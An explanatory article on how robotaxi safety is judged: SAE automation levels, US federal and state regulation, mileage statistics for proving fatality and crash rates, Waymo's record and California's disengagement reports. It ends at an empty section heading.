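# Safety assurance for robotaxis: how readiness is judged and why timelines slipped

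## What a robotaxi is and who decides that it may drive

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. Passengers order it through an app, and the driver's seat is empty or, in some newer designs, missing. Waymo, now the largest American operator, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2026, robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities and several of the largest cities in China.

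In the United States, a robotaxi's maker certifies the vehicle, the state permits its use without a driver or does not forbid it, and the operator is the first to judge whether the software drives well enough. No single authority examines the car and declares it fit to drive. Much of the argument about robotaxi safety is about what evidence the operator should have for its judgement and who else gets to see that evidence.

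### Who is driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to whatever turns up on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

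J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. The contrast that matters for taxis is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, while a person watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which people use in their own cars, is a well-known example. Even if the car goes half an hour without needing a correction, the person behind the wheel is still the driver. Within set conditions, a Level 4 system does all the driving and handles its own failures, so everyone on board is a passenger. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, distinguishes trips on which "you must drive for the entire trip", as with Level 2, from trips on which "you will not need to drive for any reason, and you may not drive", as in a robotaxi.

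A level describes how the maker intends to divide the driving between the human and the system. The maker assigns the level, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine it by watching how the car behaves. People often mistake the levels for grades of quality, but a poor Level 4 system is still Level 4. A regulator can tell from the level who is supposed to be driving, but not how well the system drives.

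A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A city taxi's domain is much wider but still limited. Waymo's cars carried no members of the public on freeways until November 2025, so its earlier driverless record comes from ordinary streets. Evidence from one domain is weak evidence about another, so an operator that adds freeways or snow must in effect make a new case that its cars are safe.

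When a part fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, engineers call the response the fallback. A person handles the fallback at Level 2, but at Level 4 the ADS must do it by bringing the car to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In the standard's example, a vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A stop in the car's current path of travel can also count, so a car may complete its fallback as designed and still block a street.

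These definitions matter in practice. Paoletto noted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that videos have shown Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power cut. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

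A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may still get help from a human. When an ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and sends information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In an example from J3016, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the remote assistant sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time, and J3016 does not count this as automation. Outsiders cannot always tell which of the two took place. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that federal crash reports have a single category for remote staff that covers both. A weakness of remote assistance is that it normally depends on the ADS detecting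 that it needs help.

During development, a test driver, whom Waymo calls a "trained autonomous specialist", sits in the car, watches the ADS and takes over when needed. The system is still Level 4 with this person present, because its design is the same. But the test driver prevents some crashes by catching the system's mistakes, so the crash record of a supervised fleet reflects both the software and the human. Researchers therefore count driverless miles, those a vehicle covers with no human driver in it, separately. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, which is slightly misleading because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, in many cases the cars had no rider either. Waymo reports that its driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in San Francisco from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

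### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It operated in 15 US cities in November 2026. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

Waymo's fleet is spread very unevenly across the 15 cities. The company does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays a breakdown that Bloomberg compiled around the start of September. It lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but little more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando and a few dozen in Denver. By that count, the first three cities have roughly two-thirds of the fleet. Service areas also vary widely, from over 900 square kilometres in Phoenix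 to 130 in Dallas.

Tesla's fleet size is harder to establish. The company started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with a human supervisor. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a tracker, based on crowd-sourced and public data, that listed more than 1,300 vehicles by early December 2026. Some of these are Cybercabs, two-door cars without pedals or a steering wheel, which ran in Austin and Dallas and were due in Miami on 10 December.

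The 10 million miles in Kothari's headline are Tesla's figure, and Tesla did not make clear whether they include miles with a supervisor on board. In *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026), James reported that the company had put its unsupervised total at just over one million miles in early September, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles by August needs similar care, because Kothari sets it beside Waymo's first 10 million, which the company drove over about ten years, almost entirely with test drivers on board. SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, and mileage claims like these are a good reason to drop it.

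Fleet size can mislead in another way, because miles driven matter more for safety statistics than the number of cars. Lambert, in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), found that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally, even though Tesla had come out ahead in Austin for one week. Waymo has roughly three times as many vehicles. The dates and counting methods do not match exactly, but the gap suggests that the average Waymo car drives considerably more miles than the average Tesla one.

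Amazon's Zoox runs a purpose-built vehicle with no driver's controls. On 5 August 2026 it announced that paid rides in Las Vegas would start the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Its San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). The figure of 2,500 vehicles a year that news stories often mention for Zoox is the limit in its federal permission, not the size of its fleet.

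China has operators on a comparable scale. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its service area in Guangzhou exceeds 1,000 square kilometres, and it also operates in Shenzhen and Shanghai. In September it began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) that Pony.ai's rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, and that Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October.

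### Federal vehicles, state drivers

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NHTSA writes safety standards for such things as brakes, lights, seat belts and airbags, and makers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. Unlike European authorities, the agency does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can later investigate a defect and require a recall. States issue licences, write traffic law, register vehicles and set insurance rules, and they or their cities regulate taxis. In California, for instance, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages to test and deploy automated vehicles, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. Texas and Florida require less, and most of Tesla's robotaxis are there.

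Lawmakers separated vehicle regulation from driver licensing when every car had a human driver. An automated driving system (ADS) fits both categories because it is vehicle equipment that does the work of a licensed driver. NHTSA can order a recall of driving software much as it can for a faulty airbag. But a manufacturer can certify that a car meets all the federal standards without showing anyone how well its software handles a left turn across traffic.

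Waymo fits its equipment to ordinary cars that already have a steering wheel and brake pedal, so the usual certification still holds. Zoox left out these controls, and some federal standards are written for vehicles that have them, so it needed an exemption from NHTSA before it could charge fares. It received the exemption on 30 July 2026. Moon, in *Amazon's Zoox is the first steering wheel-free robotaxi to get regulatory approval* (2026), described it as the first vehicle without manual controls to get that permission. Zoox faced this extra federal hurdle because of its vehicle's design, which doesn't show whether its software is better or worse than Waymo's. Zoox must also meet state requirements before it can sell rides in each new market.

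Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve driving automation, but no national rule requires them to report miles driven. Regulators and researchers can therefore count an operator's crashes but cannot calculate its crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage. Waymo does, but Teoh and colleagues had to leave other companies out of their comparison with human drivers because those companies published very limited mileage figures or none.

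### Why a driving test does not carry over

Making the software take a human driving test would reveal too little, because the test assumes abilities that almost any adult has. A candidate answers some questions about road rules, reads an eye chart and drives for perhaps twenty minutes beside an examiner. This tiny sample of driving is tolerable because the examiner does not need to check whether the candidate can tell a child from a litter bin, understand a police officer's wave, or work out that a row of cones across a lane means the lane is closed. The test only has to establish whether the candidate can also handle a car.

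Software lacks that background. An ADS might drive the examiner's route perfectly a thousand times and still fail at something no examiner would think to include. In autumn 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, one of the incidents for which the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. The case also shows a second difference from human drivers, which is that one version of the software may drive thousands of cars, all with the same fault. The next update may then remove the fault, or introduce another, in every car at once. No equivalent of the driving test exists for software, and it is not obvious what one would contain.

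In its place, operators and regulators combine partial evidence from simulations, closed-course trials of particular situations, and counts of how often test drivers have to take over on public roads. Once cars run without a human driver, they can compare crashes per driverless mile with a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving on comparable roads. For crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate on non-freeway roads between 2021 and 2024 at 68% below that of human drivers. Insurers also price the risk, and Pony AI reported that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver. Some operators assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators may grant permits step by step, so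 that a limited service produces data before a larger one begins. After launch, they monitor crash reports and complaints, and use investigations, recalls and suspensions when they find problems that the earlier evidence didn't reveal.

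## How safe is safe enough, and how many miles it takes to show it

A crash rate can justify taking the driver out of a car only if someone has decided how low the rate must be. Legislators, regulators and companies have set different standards, and a fleet can meet one and fail another.

### Four pass marks

The most familiar test is whether the ADS is safer than the average human driver in the same area. Its great advantage is that police forces already record crashes and state agencies already estimate how far people drive. Waymo uses this comparison on its public safety page. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, cites alcohol as a factor in 41% of US fatal crashes. Drunk drivers cover a small share of all miles, so a sober driver's rate of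 fatal crashes may be as much as 40% below the average. A robotaxi with a rate 10% below the average could then be more dangerous than a typical sober driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, calling for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. Waymo has the same difficulty. When it tests how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. It cannot work out how often such a person would crash per million miles, because real drivers are only like that some of the time.

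American law uses "unreasonable risk" as a standard. The California DMV must be satisfied that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, but the state's 2026 regulations do not define the term, according to the law firm Covington. A vague standard lets a regulator reject a car that has a good crash record but keeps blocking fire engines. However, operators cannot know in advance what result would pass, and outsiders cannot check whether the regulator applied the standard consistently. Waymo has adopted "absence of unreasonable risk" as its goal. Before releasing software, it claims in its safety case that its cars are safe enough. It does not treat its crash statistics as proof of that claim.

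A fourth test requires that no group of road users end up worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Waymo's record so far passes this test for injuries, with crashes that hurt pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each at least 82% below the human benchmark. However, the published figures do not separate out children or wheelchair users within those groups.

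### The cost of waiting

Setting a high safety bar for automated vehicles could lead to more deaths if human drivers go on killing people while the software improves. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths under a policy that allows automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under stricter policies that hold them back until they are 75% or 90% safer. They used 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, with different assumptions about when the vehicles arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve.

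In nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried, introducing autonomous vehicles sooner saved more lives in the short term than waiting did, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These results depend heavily on how the cars improve after release. About 35,000 people a year were dying on US roads when RAND did the work. If cars that were 10% safer did all the country's driving and never improved, they would save about 3,500 lives a year, or 105,000 over thirty years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* refers to hundreds of thousands of lives saved over the same period. Most of that saving must come from cars becoming much safer, and doing so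 sooner because they are already on the road. This is plausible for a company that studies every crash and can update its whole fleet. But if developers could learn nearly as much from supervised testing, the benefit of an early release would be much smaller.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on total deaths to judge safety. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later work, he argues that fewer deaths overall do not excuse shifting risk onto people who were safer before, such as pedestrians. He also argues that a good average can hide negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and hits someone cannot use twenty years without an accident as a defense, and Koopman thinks a company should not be able to either.

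Defenders of early deployment can reply that delay also shifts risk, onto the people whom human drivers will kill in the meantime. They can add that breakdowns of crash data like Waymo's would show whether risk was being shifted to pedestrians. That seems a good answer to the worry about risk transfer, as long as operators publish the figures, but it doesn't address negligence.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which its vehicle makes contact, so it leaves out an October 2025 crash that began with a Waymo routing error. As Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts, the error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. A little over two minutes later, an SUV steered around the Waymo without touching it and collided with a pickup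 truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo has a fair reason for the rule, since police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, but most people would blame a human who stopped there.

Such cases appear to be rare. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's likely mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A regulator could accept the average safety record and still require a fix for each of these faults, so Koopman's rule about negligence is compatible with a statistical pass mark.

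### Counting miles without a death

Any pass mark based on deaths is hard to test because deaths are rare per mile. The simplest calculation assumes that a fleet records no deaths. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the same on every mile, its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

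For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the fleet has to go far enough that a fleet with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r, or roughly 3/r

In 2013, the year that Kalra and Paddock used, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

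At 95% confidence, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test by luck one time in twenty. Testing to 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, would take only 64 million miles, while 99% confidence would take 422 million.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a much smaller figure, 30 million miles, as enough to match a human driver. It assumes one fatal accident per million hours at 30 mph, about three times Kalra and Paddock's death rate, and requires only the distance in which a human would have one such accident on average. This is a weak test, because a fleet no better than that human would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a fatal accident. The paper itself criticizes proving safety by mileage and notes that 30 million miles would only show a car to be as good as a person.

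Real fleets will have deaths, which increases the number of miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

To prove that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles if the tester accepts an even chance of missing a real improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the figure is about 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for deaths and for commoner events:

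| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

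The closer a fleet's safety is to that of human drivers, the more miles it must drive to prove a difference. Showing a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show the 10% reduction at which *The Enemy of Good* would allow deployment. Nobody could verify that reduction before deployment, so a regulator who adopted the 10% threshold would have to rely on injury data, simulation or the developer's judgement.

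Even these distances are optimistic, because the calculations assume that the death rate for human drivers is fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a robotaxi company has to beat the current rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. Google then had 55 cars, which had covered 1.3 million miles in six years. By March 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 11 billion would take more than fifty years, or about a decade with a fleet five times the size. Waymo drives these miles after release, on public streets with paying passengers, so its growth has not overturned Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. California requires at least 100,000 test miles before driverless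 commercial service, which is far too few to estimate a death rate.

### Deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. If there had been no fatal crash in those miles, the zero-event rule would have put its fatality rate below about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. That limit is almost exactly the rate for human drivers.

But Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by then and were in a third soon after, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page from a Texas injury law firm that draws on federal crash reports. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, and initial reports did not blame the Waymo.

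In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, an empty Waymo was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle ran into its left rear corner. A passing car then struck the fallen rider and drove off. This is Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reported that police found the driver.

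The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said in a preliminary account that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into an opposing lane, where he came into contact with an empty Waymo. Waymo said its car was moving at about 5 mph. The crash happened after the June cut-off, and Dallas is not among the five areas in the mileage total.

Reyes found nothing to establish that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths. If we exclude them and return to the zero-event rule, the human benchmark must change too, because the 1.09 figure includes every death, whoever was to blame. If drivers were at fault in, say, half of their fatal crashes, the benchmark for deaths they caused would be about half as high, and a fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without causing a death.

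When deaths do occur, the calculation has to use the chance that a fleet at the human rate would have had that many or fewer. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, with two to 578 million, and with three to 711 million. If an operator keeps extending the test until the fleet passes, each extension adds another chance that an unsafe fleet will pass by luck, and the risk of a false pass rises above 5%.

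Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, compared with the human figure of 1.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7, so Waymo's true rate could be less than a tenth of the human figure or more than double it.

The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's figure. It counts people killed, while Waymo's figure counts crashes involving one of its cars. A two-car crash that kills one person is one death but two involved vehicles, so a human benchmark counted in Waymo's way would generally be higher. The national rate also includes rural roads, freeways, heavy lorries and motorcycles. Waymo has published a better-matched benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet compare its own record with it, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

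Waymo publishes a combined count of crashes that cause serious injury or death. By the end of June its cars had been in about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of about 95%. By Waymo's definition, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of the three, so the count is not evidence that deaths have fallen by the same proportion. Three crashes are also too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

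Evidence other than the mileage record suggests that robotaxis would reduce deaths. Waymo's software rules out drunk driving and texting at the wheel, and the company designs it to obey speed limits. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software, and reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only software makes.

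Statisticians can combine such evidence with the mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts with a degree of prior confidence that the developer has met its engineering goal. It then calculates how many death-free miles would support a claim about the fatality rate, and how many more the fleet would need after a death. Strong prior evidence can reduce the miles needed, but it shifts the argument to how much confidence the developer had earned before road testing, which a sceptical regulator would ask about anyway.

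Waymo's record cannot yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers are, though it makes a rate several times the national one unlikely.

### Why injuries give answers sooner

Reported injuries are about seventy times as common per mile as deaths, so a fleet gathers evidence on injuries about seventy times as fast. Showing that a fleet crashes 5% less often than human drivers takes an enormous number of miles, but showing an 80% reduction takes far fewer.

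*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles with test drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the least severe kinds of collision. Waymo later reported that over 71.1 million driverless miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with about 117 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Nearly all the uncertainty in this comparison comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so the trillions of miles Americans drive each year do not make Waymo's sample too small.

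Counting airbag deployments also takes little judgement, because it is clear whether an airbag has inflated. With injuries, someone has to decide whether a sore neck counts, and many people never report one.

These more common crashes are more useful for estimating the risk of deaths if the two have similar causes. A fleet could have far fewer minor collisions at junctions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed. In Waymo's favour, its 2020 data contained no case, real or simulated, of a car leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over on its own. Crashes of that type account for 27% of US road deaths.

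### Whether old miles still count

All of this arithmetic assumes one driver with one constant rate, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strictest view, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Each release would then start again from zero. Even at 4 million miles a week, an operator would have to freeze its software for 16 months to complete one zero-event test, leaving known faults unrepaired during that time. The same rule would also exclude deaths that occurred under earlier versions, and the Tempe car was running version 10 of the fifth-generation system.

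Waymo pools data from different software releases and defends this by noting that research on automatic emergency braking often groups several manufacturers' systems together. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. Waymo accepts that the safety of next week's update is a separate question, and relies on tests of each release to answer it.

Pooling miles across versions is less worrying because mileage has grown rapidly, so recent versions account for much of the total. Waymo had 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even allowing for the later addition of Atlanta to the count, at least a third of the 271.3 million miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

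Successive versions also have much in common, including faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system because, on faster roads, either might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. This overlap is a reason to give some weight to miles driven by earlier versions. The recall also shows that a fleet can drive a very large number of miles without revealing how it handles an uncommon hazard.

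The claim is also weaker for new cities and road types. Waymo drove about 89% of its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Results vary even among established cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarises the study by Teoh and colleagues, puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. None of the areas in Waymo's published comparison gets appreciable snow, so the record is little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter.

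Freeways are a larger step because crashes at freeway speed are more likely to kill. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. When a robotaxi stops because its software can't determine how to proceed, it is usually only a nuisance on a city street. On US 101 in October 2025, a stop of this kind caused a pickup truck to go over a railing.

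Insurers use a method called credibility weighting to decide how far an old record applies to a new risk. They blend a customer's own record with a broader average and give the record more weight the more relevant data it contains. A robotaxi operator could treat old miles in the same way, counting them almost in full after a small update and discounting them heavily for a first winter of snow. The operator would have to set the discount using simulation, closed-course trials and engineering analysis, because the old miles don't show how different the new conditions are. California already requires new evidence for some changes. Covington lists seven kinds, from changes in the level of automation to changes in the days of operation, that require a modified permit and bring further mileage and safety-case requirements.

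## Disengagement counts and why California dropped them

For most of the past decade, no robotaxi fleet had driven far enough without a human driver to have a useful crash rate. People instead compared developers by miles per disengagement, the average distance a test car drove between switches from automated to manual driving. California required companies to report the underlying figures for more than ten years, and ended the requirement in April 2026.

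### What companies had to report

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the original rules in full. They defined a disengagement more narrowly than engineers usually do. A switch to manual driving counted only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company with a testing permit had to send the DMV an annual report, covering December to November, that listed monthly totals of disengagements and miles. It also had to give the type of road, the weather and other circumstances, and how long the test driver took to take control after an alert. A later version of the rule, in the California Code of Regulations, also required companies to report who or what had initiated each disengagement and to describe the causes in language a non-technical person could understand.

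The companies counted their own disengagements. The California DMV published the counts but discouraged people from using them to rank companies. In *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), it wrote that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis".

### The rankings

Journalists ranked the companies anyway, by dividing each one's test miles by its disengagements. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) listed 29 companies in order for 2020, from Waymo at 29,945 miles per disengagement to the parts maker Valeo at about half a mile.

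Waymo's average had already doubled from about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The table gives figures for Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, for selected years from 2018.

| Year to November | Waymo miles with a test driver | Waymo disengagements | Waymo miles per disengagement | Cruise miles per disengagement |
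|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | about 11,000 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | none reported |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | – |

All of these figures originally come from the companies' reports to the DMV. Hawkins's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* gives the mileages for 2018 and 2019, Claims Journal gives the 2019 averages, and The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives the 2023 figures.

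The gaps between the leaders were often tiny. If Waymo had recorded two more disengagements in 2020, it would have ranked behind Cruise. The Chinese company AutoX ranked third that year based on 40,734 miles and two disengagements.

### The last full set

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* took these figures from them:

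| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, was campaigning against a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner, but its averages follow from the counts. Together, the three companies drove about half of the more than 9 million test miles that the California DMV announced for the period in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

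The last column gives a range for miles per disengagement that accounts for chance. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. Zoox had 20 disengagements. A fleet with a true average of 12.2 a year would have a 2.5% chance of 20 or more, and a fleet with a true average of 30.9 would have a 2.5% chance of 20 or fewer. Dividing Zoox's mileage by those two limits gives a range of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The same method gives a range of about 5,600 to 168,000 miles for AutoX, which ranked third in 2020.

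The real ranges are probably even wider, because disengagements are not independent. A single software fault at one awkward junction may cause a dozen of them before engineers fix it.

Chance cannot explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo in 2025, since their ranges are far apart. But the gap does not necessarily mean that Zoox's software was three times as good as Waymo's, as the usual reading implies, because the two companies may have been counting different kinds of events on different roads.

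### What went into the count

To decide whether safety "required" a takeover, someone has to judge what the car would have done next. Developers can replay the situation in a simulator without the test driver's intervention. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub that often the car would have been fine and the driver was merely nervous. Sometimes it would have done something odd but harmless, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody nearby, and in a few cases it would have hit something. The Robot Report noted that when a simulation showed the car would have handled the situation safely, some companies might report the disengagement and others might leave it out.

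Cruise's reports show how much discretion companies had over what to report. In 2021 it advertised its results in terms of "reportable" disengagements and said it had none in the last three months of the reporting year. For the year to November 2023 it reported none, although its cars had covered about 584,000 miles with a test driver on board. At its 2020 rate, it would have had about 20. The software may have improved, or Cruise may have narrowed what it reported, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023. Mercedes-Benz also reported none in 2023, after reporting one every 26 miles in 2020.

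Companies also tested on different roads. Claims Journal reported that Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and Cruise 12,221, but that Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View. Disengagements are more common on congested city streets, so Cruise could reasonably claim that its lower figure represented better driving. Nobody could check this without knowing how many miles each company drove in the city and in the suburbs.

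The count also penalized caution. Companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, but each takeover could lower the company's published average. Chris Urmson, then head of the developer Aurora and formerly of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that drivers would feel pressure not to intervene. The published reports show no sign that any company told its drivers to hold back, but the measure was still badly designed because it rewarded them for waiting longer to take over.

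The software can also disengage out of caution. Templeton explained that test cars often hand back control when an internal check finds something unexpected, even if the program could have handled it. Of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023, test drivers initiated 191 and the system 21.

Even an honest and uniform count of disengagements would not have measured crash risk, because the reports did not give the share of takeovers that prevented a crash. Templeton roughly estimates that human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. Waymo's test cars had a disengagement every 19,234 miles, so they would have matched the human rate if one takeover in 26 had prevented such a crash. They would have been much safer than human drivers if the share was one in 200, and much more dangerous if it was one in five.

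### Driverless miles

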